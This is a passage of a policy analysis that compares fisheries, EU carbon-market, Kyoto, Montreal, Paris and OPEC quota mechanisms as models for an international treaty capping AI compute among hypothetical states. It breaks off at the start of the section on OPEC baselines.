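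Few agreements provide for fish stocks that move across borders. *Shifts and expansion in a spatially structured fish stock spanning international borders* (Shackell, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) combines American and Canadian surveys of Atlantic halibut because each country often assesses only the fish in its own waters. Managers can then mistake fish crossing a border for a change in the size of the whole stock.

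The United States and Canada do have a better arrangement for cod, haddock and yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank, a fishing ground that their border crosses. Each country's share is a weighted average of its historical catch and the portion of the stock that surveys now find on its side:

Share = w × historical share + (1 − w) × current share of the stock

The weight on history, w, started at 40% and fell to 10% by 2010. If State C had a historical share of 15% and a current one of 30%, this formula would give it 24% at first and 28.5% at the end. Both countries knew in advance how quickly the weight would fall, and the boats that depended on the old shares had several years to adjust.

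*Quantifying fish range shifts across poorly defined management boundaries* describes how American states based their shares of several east coast fish stocks on past landings. Since 2022, however, a quarter of the black sea bass quota has depended on where the fish are.

This approach does not transfer directly to compute. Fish move by themselves, so surveys of their location are little evidence of who has kept to the rules. Because owners decide where chips go, a state could raise its share by exceeding its quota if quotas followed the location of compute, which is roughly how Iceland and the Faroes raised their fishing shares. A compute formula could still phase out historical shares in the same way, but it would have to replace them with something like economic output or population.

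### Is a chipmaking state in Iceland's position?

Iceland could ignore the old key because the fish were in its own waters and it already had the boats. Most states, by contrast, import their advanced chips, so the exporting countries could enforce a compute quota by refusing to sell above it, and a state that wanted more chips would have to smuggle them.

A state with its own chip factories comes closer to Iceland's position, but few, if any, could act entirely alone. Taiwan has the most advanced factories, but they mostly make chips that foreign companies design and depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. China is probably the nearest match because it designs and makes some of its own AI chips and would not need anyone's permission to install them, though export controls keep it from buying the best chipmaking machines.

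Even a state that made all its own chips would expand more slowly than Iceland did, whose catch went from almost nothing to over 100,000 tonnes in three years. If State C could make 300,000 H100-equivalents a year, it would need almost four years to add the 1.11 million it wanted, and longer if old chips wore out. The other parties would have time to notice and make an offer, but they might also use that time to insist that the change was temporary, as Norway and the EU did.

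A chip factory that C built to escape its quota would also outlast the dispute, and C's claim would grow with the factory's output, whereas mackerel may leave Icelandic waters again. Overfishing eventually hurts the country that does it, because its own boats find fewer fish. But C would get most of the benefit from extra compute, while everyone would share any danger from the AI that C built with it.

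Under a treaty that ties quotas to a fixed base period, as the EU's keys do, C would gain nothing by building up capacity as long as the others held to the treaty. In the mackerel dispute, Norway and the EU did not hold to the existing shares. They refused when the Faroes asked for a new share before breaking with the agreement, at a time when the Faroes were catching about 14,000 tonnes a year. Five years later they gave the Faroes 156,240 tonnes.

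## The EU carbon market: fixed phases, too many permits and reserves for newcomers

The EU's carbon market holds some permits back for newcomers. The mackerel agreement, by contrast, allotted almost nothing to Iceland, a newcomer, which had to fish outside the agreement to get a real share. After companies had built up a surplus of about two billion carbon permits, EU lawmakers also added a rule that adjusts the supply every year without new talks.

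The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) started in 2005 and covers power plants, heavy industry, and some flights and shipping. These sectors produce around 40% of the EU's emissions (Abnett, 2026, *Factbox-The EU's plan to overhaul its carbon market*). A company must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. The EU caps the number of permits, auctions some and gives the rest away, and companies can trade them. The permits belong to companies, so the system has no national quotas in the strict sense. But from 2005 to 2012, each government proposed how many permits its own industry would get, which was similar to a national quota.

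### Four phases

| Phase | Who set the total | How the cap changed | How companies got permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–07 | Each government, in a national plan | Roughly level | Almost all free |
| 2008–12 | Each government, but the European Commission cut most plans | About 6.5% below the 2005 level | Mostly free |
| 2013–20 | EU law, with one cap for all countries | Down 1.74% a year | Auctions for most power plants, many free permits for industry |
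| 2021–30 | EU law | Down 2.2% a year, then 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028 | As before, with stricter rules for free permits |

Each phase had a new total number of permits. All unused permits from the first phase expired when the second began. In 2013, the EU took over setting the totals from national governments.

The yearly percentages are calculated from a fixed starting amount, so the cap falls by the same number of permits every year until lawmakers change the rate. A compute cap that started at 10 million H100-equivalents and fell each year by 4.3% of that amount, or 430,000, would reach zero after about 23 years.

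Lawmakers have sometimes changed the cap before a phase ended. The last big reform, which became law partway through the fourth phase in 2023, made the cap fall faster. It also removed 90 million permits in 2024 and another 27 million in 2026, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Companies that had planned around the original path to 2030 had less than a year's notice of the stricter one.

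### Why the first phase had too many permits

Governments wrote the first national plans in 2004, before anyone had verified emissions data for individual plants. Ministries relied largely on figures from the companies, which stood to get more permits if they reported high emissions. Many governments also added optimistic projections of economic growth. A strict government would have put its own industry at a disadvantage. The Commission reviewed the plans and cut the allocations in some, but it had no better data.

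Traders expected permits to be scarce, and by April 2006 the price was about €30. Late that month several governments disclosed their companies' verified emissions for 2005, which were lower than traders had thought, and the price roughly halved within days. Companies could not carry first-phase permits into the second phase, so any surplus would be worthless after 2007, and during that year the price fell almost to zero. The ban on carrying permits over made the collapse worse, but it also kept the surplus out of the second phase.

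Ellerman and Buchner found that emissions in 2005 were about 4% below the number of permits (*Over-Allocation or Abatement*, 2006). With a second year of data, they put the gap for 2005 and 2006 at about 3% (*Over-allocation or abatement?*, 2008). A price of up to €30 a tonne gave companies good reason to cut emissions, so the gap does not prove that governments issued too many permits.

To separate the two explanations, Ellerman and Buchner looked at how spare permits were spread across plants. If almost every plant in an industry has permits left over, generous allocation is the more likely cause. They also estimated what companies would have emitted without a carbon price, based on earlier emissions and on trends in economic growth and carbon intensity. They concluded that governments had issued too many permits but that companies had also cut emissions, probably by between 50 and 100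 million tonnes a year.

Companies received roughly 2.1 billion permits a year, so a 3% gap is about 60 million. If the estimate of real cuts is right, emissions without a carbon price would have been between 10 million tonnes below the number of permits and 40 million above it. The first cap therefore required companies to cut very little. But the estimate is rough, because it depends on the same poor pre-2005 data that governments were misled by.

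For the second phase, the Commission had verified emissions to work from, and it cut the totals that governments proposed by about 10%.

The parties to a compute treaty would probably make the same mistake if they based the first quotas on declared holdings. Suppose A, B and C declare 10 million H100-equivalents and set the cap there, but have only 9 million. They could then add 11% before reaching the cap. The error would also be harder to spot than in the carbon market, where the price fell within days of the disclosures. If states could not trade quotas, no price would reveal the excess, and the parties would learn of it only when inspectors had counted the chips.

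By then the states might have filled the gap with real chips, and correcting the quotas would mean switching some off. The parties could avoid this by freezing new installations until the first inspections are complete. They could also make the first quota table provisional and short-lived, as the EU did with its three-year first phase.

### The surplus after 2008 and the Market Stability Reserve

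The second phase began with better data, but the financial crisis then cut industrial output and emissions, while the number of permits stayed the same. Companies also bought large numbers of cheap credits for emission cuts in other countries, which they could use in place of permits. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion permits, more than a year's emissions. Companies could now carry permits forward, so the surplus outlasted the phase, and the price fell from nearly €30 in 2008 to below €5.

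The first remedy was to postpone the auction of 900 million permits. Parliament rejected this plan in April 2013 and accepted a revised version later that year. Lawmakers then agreed on a permanent mechanism, the Market Stability Reserve. According to Carbon Pulse's *Main takeaways from EU Council's MSR deal*, member states wanted the 900 million permits to go into the reserve instead of returning to the market, and the reserve to operate from 2019. Both provisions became law, so the reserve started more than ten years after the crisis that made it necessary.

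Every year the Commission publishes the number of permits in circulation, which is roughly the surplus that companies hold. That number determines how many permits the EU will auction over the following twelve months:

| Permits in circulation | What happens to auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in everything above 833 million |
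| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Less than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

If companies hold 1.5 billion permits, for example, the EU auctions 360 million fewer than planned. Governments do not vote on the adjustment, so none of them can delay it. Under a separate rule for sudden price rises, the EU automatically releases 75 million permits if the price stays above 2.4 times its average over the previous two years, according to S&P Global. An earlier version of this rule, which was never used, required the price to reach three times the average and still let the Commission decide not to act.

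Since 2023 the reserve has also cancelled permits it holds above a limit, now 400 million, and more than 3 billion have been cancelled so far. In April 2026 the Commission proposed stopping the cancellations indefinitely, as part of its response to high energy prices. Governments and Parliament instead agreed in October to keep the rule and raise the limit to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The 400 million limit applies until the new law takes effect.

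Politicians can still change an automatic rule, but it keeps working until they agree on a change. In IMF reviews, by contrast, quotas stay the same until members holding 85% of the votes agree to change them.

A compute treaty could copy this mechanism. If inspectors found only 8 million H100-equivalents under a cap of 10 million, a 24% withdrawal rate would remove 480,000 of the 2 million unused. The cap would fall to 9.52 million, then to about 9.16 million the next year if the states added no chips. But a state that expected to lose unused quota would have a reason to fill it, even with chips it did not need. Unused compute quota is also less of a threat than unused carbon permits, because a state cannot save last year's chip allowance and use it on top of this year's. A measured gain in algorithms might be a better trigger for lowering the cap.

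### How the EU revises free permits

Companies that receive free permits get them by formula:

Free permits = benchmark × output × exposure factor × reduction factor

The benchmark is a number of permits per tonne of product, which the EU derives from the most efficient 10% of plants making that product. If a cement plant makes a million tonnes a year, the benchmark is 0.7 and both factors are 1, the plant gets 700,000 free permits. If it emits 800,000 tonnes, it has to buy another 100,000 permits, and if it emits 600,000, it can sell 100,000. The exposure factor is lower for industries that are unlikely to move production abroad to avoid carbon costs.

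The Commission updates the benchmarks every five years. For 2026–2030, each benchmark falls by 0.3% to 2.5% a year, depending on how much the best plants have improved. The cut is counted over the twenty years from 2008 to 2028, the middle of the new period, so it totals between 6% and 50%. The minimum means that industries that improve slowly still lose some free permits, and the maximum keeps those that improve very fast from losing them all at once.

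The EU adjusts a plant's free permits between updates if its average output over two years differs by more than 15% from the level in its allocation. Before 2021 a plant lost permits only when its output had fallen by at least half, so some cement makers kept plants running at just over half their earlier output.

Free permits can take up about 43% of the cap, plus a buffer of 3%. If the formula gives companies more than that, the EU applies the reduction factor, which cuts everyone's free permits by the same percentage. This cut grew from about 6% in 2013 to about 22% in 2020, but the EU did not need one in 2021–2025.

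The five-year period for the new benchmarks began in January 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on them that spring and adopted them only in June. It needed them before it could hand out free permits, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation* explains.

A month later the Commission proposed to soften two of the benchmarks, for heat and fuel, which apply to products without their own. The change would give industry around 80 million more free permits by 2030, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). They would be worth about €6 billion. The Commission set the amount by calculating how much of the buffer it could use without triggering a reduction for everyone. Lobbyists can still influence technical rules like these, but the fixed total limits how much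 they can gain.

Benchmarks would be harder to use for compute. An efficient cement plant emits less carbon per tonne of cement, which is the purpose of the system. But a developer who uses chips efficiently gets more capable AI from each one, which may be what the parties want to limit. The parties might reasonably use benchmarks for harmless services such as weather forecasting, with allowances based on the compute that the best operators need.

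### Reserves for newcomers

Plants that open during a phase can also get free permits, from the new entrants' reserve. To qualify, a plant must belong to an industry that receives free permits and have started up after the cut-off date for the list of existing plants. The EU serves newcomers in the order they apply. Since 2021, existing plants that expand by more than 15% have drawn on the same reserve.

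| Phase | Size of the reserve | Unused permits | Permits of plants that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–07 | Each government decided, roughly 3% of the total on average | Governments sold or cancelled them | Most governments took them back, often for the reserve |
| 2008–12 | Each government decided, roughly 5% on average | Governments sold or cancelled them | As before |
| 2013–20 | 5% of the EU cap, including 300 million permits sold to fund clean technology | Mostly went to the Market Stability Reserve, some to the next phase | Went to the Market Stability Reserve |
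| 2021–30 | About 331 million permits at the start | Up to 200 million return to the Market Stability Reserve | Go to the new entrants' reserve |

In the current phase, then, closures help to pay for openings, and the reserve can last longer than its starting size suggests.

Suppose A, B and C had held back 5% of their 10-million cap for newcomers and divided the rest in the usual proportions. A would have 5.7 million H100-equivalents, B 2.375 million and C 1.425 million, with 500,000 in reserve. Their economies measure 60, 25 and 15 units, so each state gets 95,000 H100-equivalents per unit. State D joins in year three and asks for the same rate. If its economy measures 4 units, D receives 380,000 from the reserve and the other quotas stay the same. If it measures 8 units, D's claim is 760,000, or 260,000 more than the reserve holds. The parties could give D only 500,000, or they could scale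 down all four quotas, including D's, by the same percentage, as the EU does with its reduction factor.

| H100-equivalents (millions) | Before D joins | D has 4 units | D has 8 units, all quotas scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 5.700 | 5.700 | 5.556 |
| State B | 2.375 | 2.375 | 2.315 |
| State C | 1.425 | 1.425 | 1.389 |
| State D | – | 0.380 | 0.741 |
| Reserve | 0.500 | 0.120 | 0 |

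A loses 144,000 when the larger D joins. If the parties had handed out all 10 million at signing, A would have lost 444,000, probably in working chips. The reserve leaves A with 300,000 less at the start, but A can plan for that before it builds anything.

The parties would also have to decide what to do with the 120,000 left over if D is small. If they shared it out at the end of the period, A would get 72,000, so A would gain from keeping other applicants out. Cancelling the remainder would remove that motive.

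D would probably own chips already when it joined. When new countries or industries enter the EU carbon market, the EU raises the cap by adding permits to cover their existing emissions. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Germany's Öko-Institut, notes that the Commission plans to do this again when it brings in waste incinerators. If D arrived with 300,000 H100-equivalents, the parties could likewise raise the cap by that amount, and the world would have no more compute than before. They would need an early cut-off date for counting D's chips, or D could stock up just before joining.

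A plant that closes stops emitting, so another plant can safely use its permits. But if state C left the treaty and kept its chips, adding its quota to the reserve would let the other states expand while C went on computing.

### The Commission's plans for after 2030

EU law requires regular reviews of the carbon market. In July 2026 the Commission proposed rules for a fifth phase, from 2031 to 2040. ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, calls this review one of the most consequential since the system began.

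The cap would fall more slowly, by 3.7% a year until 2035 and 1.7% after that. At the present rate it would reach zero around 2040, which goes further than EU climate law requires, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). Under the proposal, companies would receive new permits until about 2048.

The lower rate of 1.7% from 2036 depends on the EU being able to buy international credits, which pay for emission cuts in other countries. If too few good credits are available, the rate would be 2.7%. The Commission would report on the availability of credits in January 2033. A compute treaty could similarly tighten its cap at a faster rate by default, and at a slower rate if safety research met certain conditions by a fixed date.

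The Commission would also change the Market Stability Reserve. The reserve would take in 12% of the permits in circulation instead of 24%, and its trigger levels would fall by 4% a year from 2029. Fixed triggers work poorly in a shrinking market. By 2040 the cap for the 27 EU countries would be 302 million permits, so a surplus of 833 million would cover almost three years.

Industries such as steel and cement are due to lose their free permits by 2034, as the EU phases in a carbon charge on competing imports. The Commission would move that date to 2038. Most companies would get 80% of their free permits once they had an approved plan to invest in cleaner production in Europe, and the other 20% after making the investment. The most efficient 10% of plants would be exempt from these conditions.

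Graichen and colleagues expect the plan to create a new surplus. The Commission would issue 250 million permits on top of the cap to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and another 400 million by 2030 for an industrial investment fund. Companies would also still hold permits from earlier years. If these extra permits gradually entered the market, emissions in 2040 could be twice the cap. Graichen and colleagues would keep the present rate of decline until at least 2035. The Commission maintains that its plan meets the EU's target of a 90% cut in net emissions by 2040.

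Governments and Parliament must now negotiate the final law, which can take a year. A leaked compromise text would further protect industry from rising carbon costs, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). Environmental groups object to the text's concessions on free permits and international credits.

### Majority votes

The EU can change its carbon market because governments that support a reform can usually outvote those that oppose it. A reform needs a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Poland voted against the Market Stability Reserve and then sued, arguing that a measure with such a large effect on its energy supply required unanimity. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2018.

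Poland won an earlier case in 2009, when an EU court annulled the Commission's cuts to the Polish and Estonian plans for the second phase. The court did so because the law at the time left those totals to national governments. The Commission could review a plan but could not replace a country's figures with its own. Similarly, a treaty secretariat that found a state's declared compute too high could not correct the number unless the treaty explicitly gave it that power.

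A, B and C would have no common parliament and probably no majority votes, so their best chance of an automatic adjustment is to write it into the treaty at signing, with its triggers and percentages. But a badly chosen trigger would be hard to correct if every later change needed all three states to agree. The EU has already doubled its reserve's withdrawal rate once and may now halve it.

A member state also cannot leave the carbon market without leaving the EU and losing the other benefits of membership. Britain left the EU for other reasons and has run its own carbon market since 2021. A state that left a compute treaty might give up much less, perhaps only access to imported chips and the other parties' promise to respect their own limits.

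## The Kyoto Protocol: commitment periods and the gap between them

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, each country had to accept its own new limit, and three quarters of the parties then had to ratify the whole set. In the EU, by contrast, governments can outvote a member that opposes a change to the carbon market. Kyoto's first limits ended on schedule in 2012, but their successors did not become law until 31 December 2020.

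### Limits for five years

The protocol gave fewer than forty industrialised countries a limit on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. Each limit was a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990:

Allowed emissions = base-year emissions × percentage × number of years

The percentage was 92 for most of western Europe, 94 for Japan and Canada, 100 for Russia and Ukraine, and 108 for Australia. A country that emitted a billion tonnes in 1990 and had a limit of 92% could emit 4.6 billion tonnes over the five years. It received one tradable unit for each of those tonnes. It could emit more in a year with a cold winter or an economic boom, as long as its five-year total stayed within the limit.

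The protocol set no limits for 2013 or later. The parties had to begin considering the next period at least seven years before the first one ended. They began on time, in December 2005, but had no deadline for finishing.

Short periods had several advantages. In 1997 nobody knew how quickly clean technology would get cheaper or how serious scientists would think climate change was in 2015. A government can also make a more credible promise about the next few years than about a time when its successors will be in office. Each new period was also a chance to bring in more countries.

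Investors objected that a coal or gas plant runs for thirty years or more, so a company that built one in 2008 knew the limits for only the first few years of the plant's life. The same uncertainty helped push the price of credits from emission cuts in developing countries from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by 2013, because nobody could tell who would need them after 2012. The recession and new EU restrictions also contributed.

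The parties argued again over the length of the second period. Small island states wanted another five years, to avoid being stuck with weak targets, while the EU wanted eight, to match its own climate laws. The parties settled on eight years and agreed to revisit the targets by 2014, but only to tighten them.

### Seven years of talks, eight years of ratification

The parties missed their first opportunity to adopt new limits at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009. Proposed amendments had to reach all parties six months in advance, so the working group needed to circulate its text by 17 June, according to the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2009).

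Several countries took no target for the second period. Russia and Japan wrote in December 2010 that they would not take one, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013). Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left the protocol a year later, 16 days before the first period ended. Its emissions were well above its limit, and by leaving it avoided having to buy units to cover the excess. New Zealand remained a party but set its next target outside the protocol. The United States had never ratified it.

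The rest adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, 23 days before the first commitment period ended. The amendment required the participating countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 18% below 1990 levels in 2013–2020.

The Doha Amendment needed 144 acceptances to enter into force, according to the UNFCCC. Only 37 countries had targets under it, so at least 107 acceptances had to come from countries whose emissions it did not limit, and most of them had little reason to hurry. By August 2017, more than halfway through the commitment period, 80 parties had accepted, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 80 Ratifications* (2017). Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline. The amendment entered into force ninety days later,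 on 31 December, the last day of the period it governed.

A compute treaty could avoid part of this delay by counting only the acceptances of states that have quotas.

### What bound the parties in the meantime

The Doha decision offered two ways to cover the gap. A party could notify the UN that it was applying the amendment provisionally, treating it as binding before it entered into force. Any other party with a target would carry out its commitments from January 2013 "in a manner consistent with their national legislation or domestic processes", so in practice a country's obligations depended largely on its own laws.

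This was enough for the EU, because its carbon market and national targets already had legal force up to 2020. By that year its emissions were about 30% below the 1990 level, compared with a target of 20%, though some of the drop was due to the pandemic. The protocol also stayed in force, so countries still had to report their emissions and settle their accounts for 2008–2012.

The gap did cause problems with the details. Parties settled some of the rules for the second period only at the Paris summit in December 2015, according to Third World Network, a campaign group that follows the talks. The amendment also let a country tighten its target faster by proposing a lower percentage for itself. The change would pass unless more than three quarters of the parties voting objected, and it would take effect the following January without ratification. But because this procedure was part of the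 amendment, it had no legal force until the period was over.

A compute treaty would be more exposed to such a gap. If State A had no domestic law limiting its chips, it could install as many as it liked once the first quota table expired. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring each state to put its quota into national law at the start, with no end date.

### Thirteen billion spare units

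Countries in the former Soviet bloc received far more units than they could use. Russia's limit was its 1990 emissions level, but its economy then collapsed. In 2007 its emissions were still 34% below that level, according to FIIA (2017), a Finnish research institute. Over five years at that rate, Russia would accumulate spare units equal to 1.7 times its 1990 emissions.

By the end of 2012, countries had a combined surplus of about 13 billion units. Russia held 5.8 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion, according to *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013). The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2012) calculated that the total was almost three times the EU's annual emissions. Countries with targets could have used the units to avoid any further cuts until well after 2020.

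The base year was already out of date when negotiators chose it. Emissions in Russia, Ukraine and most of central and eastern Europe had dropped sharply by 1997, so negotiators could foresee the surplus, which helped make the treaty attractive to those countries. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the protocol could not have entered into force without Russia's consent. FIIA notes that the hardship of the 1990s left Russia feeling entitled to grow again.

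The protocol allowed countries to carry unused units into the next period. Developing countries proposed strict limits on this, but Poland opposed any change to the rule and kept the EU from taking a position until the second week of the Doha talks. PBL, a Dutch government research agency, had warned before Copenhagen that cancelling the surplus units against Russia's will might drive Russia out of the treaty. The parties did not cancel them, but Russia still declined a new target.

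The Doha compromise let countries keep their old units but left few ways to use them. A country could draw on its own surplus only if its emissions exceeded its new limit. It could also buy old units from others, up to 2% of its own allocation for the first period. Countries without a new target, such as Russia, could not sell to those that had one. Australia, Japan, Norway and three smaller countries promised not to buy any old units, and EU law did not allow old units to be used.

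A second rule stopped the surplus from building up again. If a country's new limit was higher than its average emissions in 2008–2010, the difference would be cancelled. Kollmuss gives figures for the three countries it affected most:

| Million tonnes | New limit, per year | Average emissions, 2008–2010 | Units to cancel over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 706.5 | 389.9 | 2,532 |
| Kazakhstan | 342.1 | 255.3 | 695 |
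| Belarus | 122.5 | 89.3 | 265 |

Ukraine's new target of 24% below 1990 levels would have let its emissions rise by 81%, although it looked ambitious. Kollmuss expected the participating countries to be 2.2 billion units short over the period with the rule, and to have 2.7 billion to spare without it. All three countries threatened to withdraw. In a note to the amendment, Ukraine rejected any limit on the use of its "legitimately acquired sovereign property".

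Like the EU's fishing shares, the limit under this rule was based on years that had already passed, so no country could raise it by polluting more. A compute treaty could trim unused quota in the same way, using inspection data from before the parties agreed on the rule.

Carrying quota forward would be more dangerous for compute than for carbon if the treaty limited use instead of hardware. Suppose State B may use 2.5 million H100-equivalents in any year but, after an economic crisis, uses 34% less for five years. It would save up 4.25 million H100-equivalent years. If it could obtain the chips, it could use all of this in year six and run 6.75 million H100-equivalents, more than State A's quota. Total use would reach 14.25 million under a cap of 10 million. It makes little difference to the climate whether a country emits a tonne in 2012 or 2018, but a sudden burst of compute could train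 a system that the treaty was supposed to prevent. The parties should let unused quota lapse each year and agree to this at signing, before any state has a surplus it wants to keep.

### A closed list of countries

Kyoto limited emissions only for the countries on its list. Developing countries had no targets, on the grounds that rich countries had caused most of the warming and could better afford to act. This was a reasonable starting point, but the protocol had no rule for moving a country onto the list as its economy grew. Adding a country required an amendment and that country's written consent.

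Adding a target was slow even for a country that volunteered for one. The parties adopted an amendment in 2006 to give Belarus a target, but it had still not entered into force when they met in Doha six years later.

Meanwhile, emissions grew fastest in countries outside the list. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, and neither had a limit under Kyoto. Japan, Russia and Canada complained that a second period would leave out the biggest emitters. The countries that did take part emitted about 6.2 billion tonnes a year in 2008–2010, by Kollmuss's figures, or roughly an eighth of the world total.

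Some of the countries that stayed would make deeper cuts only if others also acted. The EU offered to cut its emissions by 30% instead of 20% if other developed countries made comparable commitments and developing countries contributed adequately. Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein attached similar conditions. These governments did not want to take on higher costs while competitors remained free to grow.

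A compute treaty that limited only today's largest holders would face the same objection within a few years. The parties could set a threshold in advance, so that any member whose holdings pass, for example, 300,000 H100-equivalents becomes subject to a quota set by the usual formula. States would accept this rule when they joined, while they were still well below the threshold. The rule would not apply to states that never joined.

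### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a much faster procedure. The parties can tighten the controls on a chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification.

Parties must first try to reach consensus. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, explains that if they failed, the original text allowed two thirds of the parties present and voting to decide, provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, and that an amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this consumption test. The two thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. The parties have apparently always reached consensus, though the possibility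 of a vote may have made that easier.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. The parties adopted one set of changes on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The Doha Amendment took eight years. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

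The procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which countries must ratify. In September 1997 the parties used both procedures at the same meeting.

Montreal had advantages that a compute treaty might lack. Companies found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, and rich countries paid for much of the switch in poorer ones. Adjustments also seldom set one country against another, because they bring forward the same deadlines for a whole group of countries, and each member gives up the same percentage of its own baseline. Adjustments are therefore a good precedent for lowering a compute cap, but a weaker one for moving quota from State A to State C.

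The voting rule would also matter a great deal in a small treaty. Under Montreal's original rule, with compute holdings in place of consumption, B and C would have two of the three votes but only 40% of the compute, so they could not outvote A. A could pass a change with the support of either B or C. If the treaty instead grouped A and B as large holders, put C in a group of its own, and required a majority in each group, all three would have to agree.

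### National pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the negotiated limits with pledges, called nationally determined contributions, that each country writes for itself. A country must submit a new pledge every five years but has no legal duty to achieve it. Pledges do not need ratification, so they cannot be delayed in the way the Doha Amendment was.

Participation rose after Kyoto. Its second period set targets for 37 countries, while 194 parties had submitted pledges under the Paris Agreement before the latest round, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. Those parties include China and India, which had no Kyoto limits.

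Most countries were late with the latest round of pledges, which was due in February 2025 and mostly sets targets for 2035. IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs* reports that only 64 new pledges, covering about 30% of global emissions, had arrived by the end of September. UNDP, the UN's development programme, reports that another 53 parties submitted theirs in November and more than 50 put theirs off until 2026. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) puts the count at 167 by 18 November 2026. Lateness did less harm than under Kyoto because one country's delay did not hold up anyone else's pledge.

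The pledges that the UN had received by August 2026 are weak. They would cut global emissions by 6% from 2019 levels by 2035, about a tenth of what scientists consider necessary to limit warming to 1.5 °C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming by 2100 at 2.6 °C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before the round. Some projections from before 2015 were above 4 °C, but cheaper solar and wind power probably explain much of the improvement since then.

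The United States began its second withdrawal in January 2025 and completed it a year later. The IEA treats the American pledges as abandoned. In January 2026 the Trump administration extended the withdrawal to the UN climate convention itself, according to LSEG, a financial data company. No other country's pledge changed automatically, and nobody had to make up for the missing American cuts, because there was no fixed total to divide again.

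At the November 2026 summit in Antalya, governments also failed to agree on clearer guidance for what a pledge should contain, so the item moves automatically to the next session (Chatterjee and Kung, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026). The summit's main text failed too, after the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026), but the pledges stay in place.

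If A, B and C adopted this model, each would announce its own compute limit, and nothing would keep the three limits within a safe total. The mackerel quotas show how far the sum of such claims can exceed that total. Pledges could still be a useful first step, since they would get states used to counting and reporting their chips.

### Which compute changes should need ratification

The treaties' procedures for new limits differ most in how many governments and legislatures have to act:

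| Change | Who must agree | Ratification | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Kyoto limits (Doha) | Each country for its own limit, and three quarters of all parties | Yes | 8 years |
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two thirds with majorities in both groups | No | 8 months for most of the 1995 changes |
| Paris pledge | The country itself | No | None |

The Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period took seven years to negotiate and another eight to ratify. At that pace, parties to a compute treaty with five-year quota tables would have to start work on the fourth table on the day the first took effect. Starting earlier would not solve this, so most revisions have to take effect without ratification.

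Under the Montreal approach, national legislatures would approve the procedure once, at signing, and the parties would decide later changes by vote. These changes could include lowering the cap, applying the agreed formula to new data and setting conversion rates for new chips. A new formula, a new voting rule or an extension to another kind of hardware would still need ratification.

Legislatures would probably want to limit what they delegated. They might allow each revision to cut a state's quota by up to 5% without their approval. State A would then need three revisions to go from 6 million H100-equivalents to the 5.22 million that the formula gives it after ten years. C would have to wait, but for much less time than if A's legislature had to approve every cut.

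The treaty should also set a date for finishing each table, which Kyoto lacked. If a table runs to the end of year ten, the parties could vote by the end of year nine. Six months' notice would leave some time for disputes, and A would have a year to plan which chips to switch off. An early vote means using older data, which would widen C's shortfall if its share of the three economies kept growing. That drawback seems acceptable, since a late table could leave all three states with no quotas.

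## OPEC production quotas: baselines, spare capacity and members who leave

The Doha Amendment took eight years to become law, but oil exporters can change their limits within weeks because ministers decide by video call and no parliament has to ratify the result. On 1 November 2026, seven of them set their targets for December, according to Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026). Quick revision has not prevented disputes over quotas. Angola left the group after such a dispute at the start of 2024, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did the same in May 2026.

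The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was founded in 1960 and has set production quotas since 1982. Since the end of 2016 it has worked with Russia and other exporters in a wider group, OPEC+, which now has 21 members. These members limit production to keep the price of oil up.

### Baselines and cuts

Each member has a baseline, which is the level of output from which the group measures its cuts:

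Quota = baseline × (1 − cut)

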